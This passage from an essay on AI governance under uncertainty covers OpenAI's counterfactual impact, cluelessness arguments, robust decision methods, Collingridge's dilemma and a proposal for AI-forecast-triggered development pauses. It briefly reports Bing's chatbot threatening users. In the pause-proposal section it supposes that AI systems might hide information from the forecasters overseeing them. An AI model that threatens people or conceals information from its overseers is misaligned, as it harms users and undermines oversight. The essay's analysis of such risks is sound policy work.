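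These records could narrow the estimate of how much sooner the boom came, but they wouldn't show whether the benefits were worth the lost time. Suppose that without OpenAI, 100 people would have worked on AI safety from 2016 until dangerous AI arrived in 2032, a total of 1,600 years of work. If OpenAI brought the date forward to 2030, the number of safety researchers would have to rise by more than 14% to make up for the two lost years. OpenAI probably raised it by more than that, counting the people it trained and those who took up safety work because it alarmed them. Governments would also have two fewer years to prepare, though each year of research might be more useful with powerful models to study. People who weigh these effects differently could agree on all the dates and headcounts but disagree about whether OpenAI's overall effect was good or bad.

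### Why one case is easier to judge

The cases differ mainly in how directly and quickly the action led to the result. A ban on selling a chip directly reduces legal sales of that chip, and analysts could see within a year that companies were evading it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that changed the industry, seven years after its founding, and each of those years added events that might have happened without OpenAI.

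The effects of the chip controls also depended on fewer actors than the effects of founding OpenAI did. A handful of governments and chipmakers decided most of what happened under the controls, although around a hundred known resellers handled smuggled chips and many others surely went unnoticed. OpenAI began with about a dozen people, but its influence depended on everyone who later joined, funded, copied or left it. An organisation can also change its own aims, so the founders in effect had to forecast what their successors would do once the work became expensive and very profitable. Their public forecast was wrong within four years.

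The direction of the response to the chip controls was fairly easy to predict because an opponent had good reasons to defeat them, so someone was bound to look for gaps in the rules. OpenAI's competitors had no reason to undo its founding and instead imitated it. Imitation is harder to foresee as a harm because each imitator looks like another counterweight.

Analysts broadly agree on how to count chips, even if the counts are rough. There is no such unit for measuring OpenAI's effects, and the same event can count both for and against it. When employees left to start Anthropic, they furthered the aim of OpenAI's founders to spread AI among more companies, but they also brought closer the race that the founders' critics had feared.

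## What the evidence implies for AI strategy research

AI strategy researchers try to work out which governance interventions are worth pursuing. Many of the effects they care about are slow and hard to count, like OpenAI's. Some researchers want to improve the concepts and models they use to make predictions. Others doubt this will ever reveal long-run effects, so they look for policies that depend less on prediction or that governments can correct later.

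### Better concepts and models

People who favour more research can point to avoidable errors. Experts could not tell when punishment would help groups in the public goods games, but an ordinary statistical model captured much of the pattern. Asking people a few questions about their intentions improved forecasts of Dutch births in a way that decades of official records could not. An engineer who read the 2022 chip rules closely could have found the gap that Nvidia used.

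Even modestly better estimates would reduce sign uncertainty. Suppose, as before, that a licensing law lowers risk by 20 units through caution at home and raises it by 18 through faster work abroad. If an analyst's estimates of the two effects have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the estimated net effect will have the wrong sign 39% of the time. Halving the errors lowers this to 29%, and halving them again lowers it to 13%.

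A mistake about this law would do little harm, since rejecting it would lose a net benefit of only 2 units. Research is worth more when the possible effects differ widely, such as when rivals might either copy a rule or use it to overtake the country that passed it.

Better models have to be built from measured effects, and AI laws have produced hardly any. Researchers can borrow some evidence from older industries. Governments have licensed medicines, banks and nuclear plants for decades, and historians could record how often companies moved abroad, won exemptions or split themselves up to stay below a threshold. This would give base rates for the licensing law, although researchers would still have to judge which industry AI most resembles.

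Better concepts and models are therefore likely to help most with questions that come up often and are answered soon, such as which bills pass and how companies avoid a threshold. They are likely to help much less with estimating how one treaty changes the chance of a catastrophe in 2045, because there is only one such treaty and the answer will come too late to improve the model.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

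Philosophers call it cluelessness when we cannot tell which of two acts will have better consequences overall. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and then many of the people they pass. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly a consequence of the help.

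Greaves argues that an act's unforeseeable effects neither fade over time nor cancel out. Suppose an act has a foreseen benefit of 5 units and 10,000 independent, unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. The standard deviation of their sum is 100, so the act turns out better than doing nothing only about 52% of the time.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her leads to one. The unforeseeable effects therefore have an expected value of zero, so helping her still has an expected value of 5 units.

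This reasoning treats two possibilities as equally likely when nobody has more reason to believe one than the other. Applying that principle everywhere leads to contradictions. For example, a book of unknown colour would have a one in two chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a one in ten chance if the options are ten different colours. Greaves accepts this, and defends the principle only for cases where the possibilities mirror each other exactly.

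Large policy decisions often involve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen consequences will tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population, perhaps for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, nothing justifies assuming that they cancel out.

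The licensing law, for example, might create a regulator whose expertise proves valuable decades later, or it might leave AI in the hands of a few companies that can afford licences. Evidence about one outcome is of little use in judging the other.

Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should hold a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose a law will do either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm, and an official finds every probability of good between 0.4 and 0.7 equally defensible. The law's expected value then ranges from −0.2 to +0.4, so its sign is indeterminate. Discovering an extra benefit of 0.1 would not determine the sign, because the range would still include zero.

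Greaves is tentative about how much this matters. Choosing a degree or a job has the same structure, and most people do so without feeling paralysed.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an online post also titled *Cluelessness*, draws the more radical conclusion that concern for the good of everyone, however distant, never justifies preferring one action to another. On this view, such a preference requires reason to think that an ideally rational version of ourselves would expect better total consequences from that action. We can't say what that ideal reasoner would expect if our picture of the consequences is too coarse. DiGiovanni argues that it always is because of unawareness, meaning that many possible consequences have not occurred to us in much detail, or at all.

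DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness, because discovering a new consequence should change our beliefs about the ones still undiscovered. For example, someone who learns that campaigning about AI risk also attracted people to build AI has reason to suspect that other campaigns have hidden harms, but no obvious way to estimate how large they are.

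Others reply that we should act on our best guess. They point out that unawareness affects every decision, even whether to eat a sandwich, since nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might do harm. Forecasters of wars and elections can't list every possibility either, and they still beat chance. Questions about the more distant future are harder, but there is no obvious point at which a best guess becomes worthless. People can also have good reasons they can't spell out. Mathematicians, for instance, often sense correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it.

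DiGiovanni answers a similar objection, which he attributes to Ngo, by proposing that two actions become impossible to compare once the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Eating the sandwich comes out better under any reasonable choice, but different reasonable assumptions about the far future can reverse the conclusion about an AI policy.

One reader of DiGiovanni's post argued that cluelessness makes no practical difference because it never favours an alternative, so people may as well do what they already planned. This is reasonable when people have to choose and the options cost about the same. If a law will do either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm, a guess about which one that is right 52% of the time is worth 0.04 units on average. That is better than nothing, but it can't justify a law that costs companies 0.2 units, and nobody has shown that guesses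 about long-run effects are right even 52% of the time.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* recommends giving more weight to simple, robust arguments than to complex, fragile ones. This is sensible, since an argument with more steps has more places to go wrong. DiGiovanni replies that we would still need a reason to think such rules of thumb track an action's total consequences. The argument for founding OpenAI was simple (it would be better if Google did not control the most powerful AI), yet people still disagree about whether OpenAI did more good than harm.

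DiGiovanni also suggests that researchers could narrow the disagreement by testing forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often people have discovered major considerations they had overlooked. Best guesses about the far future would deserve little trust if accuracy collapsed in the fields where such discoveries were most frequent, and more trust if it declined only slightly.

The argument from unawareness concerns the total good across all of space and time, so it has much less force for most of what governments decide. A minister who wants fewer AI incidents over the next five years has relevant experience to draw on, and DiGiovanni accepts that people can make ordinary decisions of this kind. He also accepts that values such as honesty and compassion can guide people who are clueless about the total good.

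### Policies that do tolerably well in many futures

Planners who can't agree on probabilities can still ask how badly each option might turn out. They call a situation deeply uncertain when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. Analysts test a proposed policy in thousands of simulated futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to address them and test it again. Simulated societies could supply some of these futures.

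There are several ways to define a robust choice, and they can lead to different choices. The invented figures in this table give the benefit of two policies compared with doing nothing.

| | AI stays manageable | Dangers grow slowly | Dangers grow suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| Emergency preparedness | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A planner who never wants to do worse than doing nothing will choose preparedness. Another common rule is to minimise the greatest regret, meaning the gap in results between the chosen policy and the best policy for the future that occurs. Licensing has a greatest regret of 7, when AI stays manageable, and preparedness has a greatest regret of 8, when dangers grow suddenly, so this rule favours licensing. If the planner had left sudden danger off the list of futures, the greatest regret for preparedness would have been only 1, and both rules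 would have favoured preparedness.

With robust methods, researchers don't need to assign exact probabilities to futures, but they must still judge which futures to include. That is somewhat easier, though they may leave out important futures they haven't thought of.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect AI to become much better than people at forecasting politics. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) also argues that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

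Kapoor and Narayanan recommend building resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong, through early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for institutions such as the free press. They call these "no regret" policies because they expect them to help however AI develops. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, for example by funding research on how criminals use AI and by considering how a policy would affect the available evidence when they decide whether to adopt it.

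Calling a policy "no regret" is a prediction, and it may be wrong for some policies. Kapoor and Narayanan count funding for research on AI risks as no-regret, but the 2017 method for training AI on human judgements was safety research that also helped to create ChatGPT. Whistleblower protection seems safer, because it is hard to think of a large harm it would cause.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a further group of measures, including open release of models and competition between regulators, to help if AI develops like earlier technologies. They accept that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. People who think superintelligence is near will object that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

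### When waiting for evidence costs too much

Hedging can also fail when harm spreads quickly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI has much in common with epidemics and financial markets. Its parts interact, its outputs feed back into its inputs, and a fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it. They recommend acting early and at scale, adapting rules as conditions change, and intervening on weaker evidence.

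The case for acting on weaker evidence depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a harm of 1 unit doubles every month, and a precaution that would stop its growth does 2 units of harm a month. During six months of waiting for better evidence, the original harm would grow to 64 units. Six months of precaution would prevent 63 of those units and do 12 units of harm, so it is worth taking if there is more than about a 19% chance that the danger is real. If the original harm grew by only 1 unit a month, the precaution would prevent 6 units and would not be worth taking even if the danger were certain.

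The right standard of evidence therefore depends on which kind of growth AI dangers follow, and nobody has measured this. Kolt and colleagues accept that it varies, and would look at how closely an AI system is connected to others. A fault in software that runs many power stations could spread in minutes, but a biased hiring tool used by one company does harm at a steadier rate. This suggests lower standards of evidence for some uses of AI but not others.

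The evidence may also not emerge on its own. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such demands can make evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in early 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. Industries have also exploited demands for proof. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence.

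A good safety record can mislead too. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what companies may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. They argue that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to hurry with rules that make companies register large models or report incidents. They list 15 aims of the second kind, including outside risk assessments, records of computing power and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States had adopted one each.

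Mandatory incident reporting seems the best answer to people who want more evidence before they regulate. It would also help researchers measure the effects of later laws, since nobody can tell whether a licensing law reduced incidents unless someone was already counting them. The count has to start early, because a new duty to report will make incidents appear to rise. Reporting can reveal near misses and gradual harms, but not a danger that gives no warning.

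### Acting, watching and adjusting

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the underlying problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but can't foresee its harms. Early in the twentieth century, for instance, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive.

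Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A simple example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of good with probability 0.55 and 1 unit of harm otherwise. Adopting it blind is worth 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10. Now suppose that an early sign of the policy's effect is right 70% of the time, and that the government can hold the policy back until it sees the sign. It then adopts the policy only if the sign is good, which gives

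value = 0.55 × 0.7 − 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.385 − 0.135 = 0.25.

Although the sign is wrong 30% of the time, it makes the decision two and a half times as valuable. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the decision's value by 0.01, to a maximum of 0.55 for a perfect sign. A sign that is right less than 55% of the time adds nothing, because the government would do better to adopt the policy regardless of the sign. Research that makes early signs more accurate can therefore improve decisions even without progress on predicting effects beforehand.

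The calculation assumes that the sign appears before the government has to commit. Often it won't, because nobody can see how companies respond to a licensing law until there is one. A government can sometimes avoid this problem by running a pilot or copying a country that has already tried the policy. Otherwise it has to adopt the policy first and repeal it if the sign is bad. If repeal undoes all the effects, the value is still 0.25. If it undoes half, the value falls to 0.175, and if it undoes none, to 0.10, the same as with no sign.

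Waiting can also reduce the benefit. A rule on releasing dangerous models does less good once companies have released them, but complying with it may cost just as much. In the example, if the possible harm stays at 1 unit, acting without the evidence becomes better than waiting once the wait would shrink the possible benefit below about 0.61 units.

Governments must also be willing and able to act on what they observe. American officials took four years to close the rental gap in the chip controls, and when they loosened the controls, the old market did not return. Some of the policy's effects had become permanent while people were still debating what the signs meant.

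Legislators can make correction easier by letting a regulator move a threshold, or by writing a law that expires unless they renew it. But opponents can use this flexibility too. Kolt and colleagues list ways in which major AI rules can change. President Biden's 2023 executive order was among the most flexible, and his successor revoked it with a single order. They also found that none of the rules they examined specifies what information should lead to a change. They think this may be an advantage, since nobody can list every contingency beforehand. But it also lets officials put off a change indefinitely.

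Rules with fixed triggers avoid that problem when there is something reliable to measure. The long-term plan for flood defences on the Thames ties its larger works to sea level rise, which is slow enough to leave decades for building. AI has no comparable measure. Many proposals use capabilities instead, and would require a company to add safeguards once its model passes a certain test, but the test may miss the ability that matters or detect it too late.

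In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes using forecasts to decide when to pause AI development. AI systems controlled by an outside agency would read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company and forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months if the company went ahead with its plans. Development would pause if the probability were high enough, and could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a set period. One sample question is whether a biological incident would kill at least a million people within about a year of a model's release if it were released without certain safeguards.

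This could solve part of Collingridge's dilemma, since a good forecast gives warning before the harm appears. It would also use information that public forecasters never see. In June 2026, Abaluck judged that the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that they were probably as accurate as superforecasters.

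Systems that forecast ordinary events accurately may not forecast disasters accurately, so Abaluck would first test them on more frequent events, such as model releases, security incidents and results on biology tests. That would show whether inside information helps, but estimating the risk of a million deaths from a biology test result would still require judgement. If the trigger stops a release because of a forecast of disaster, nobody will find out whether the release would have been disastrous. Companies, or the AI systems themselves, would also have a reason to hide information from the forecasters.

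Abaluck concedes that the right threshold is unsettled, and that it would be more useful to know how much each possible response would reduce the risk. The threshold depends on that reduction. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as a pause. If a pause removes half of the risk, it is worth imposing whenever the risk exceeds 0.2%. If it removes only a twentieth, because rivals don't pause, the threshold is 2%. A regulator who forecasts only the danger can't know which threshold to use, so the rule still requires a forecast of the response's effect.

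### Matching methods to questions

Strategy researchers can usually use different approaches for different questions about the same law, because some are much harder to answer than others. The ratings below are rough judgements because most of the evidence comes from bills, trials and games, and little comes from the measured effects of AI laws.

| Question about the licensing law | Likely predictability | Suitable method |
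|---|---|---|
| Will the legislature adopt it? | High shortly before a vote, much lower years ahead | Base rates for similar bills, adjusted by averaging several independent forecasts |
| Will developers comply directly? | Fairly good for the direction, moderate for the size | Searches of the draft for loopholes, pilots, comparisons of companies just above and below a threshold |
| How will rivals react? | Often good for the direction when rivals have a clear motive, poor for size and timing | Separate forecasts for each rival, simulations that look for overlooked responses, monitoring with a date for revising the rule |
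| Will it do more good than harm in the long run? | Poor, unless nearly all large effects point the same way | A list of the main pathways and what would reverse each, a preference for options that do tolerably well in many futures, and early action where delay would be irreversible |
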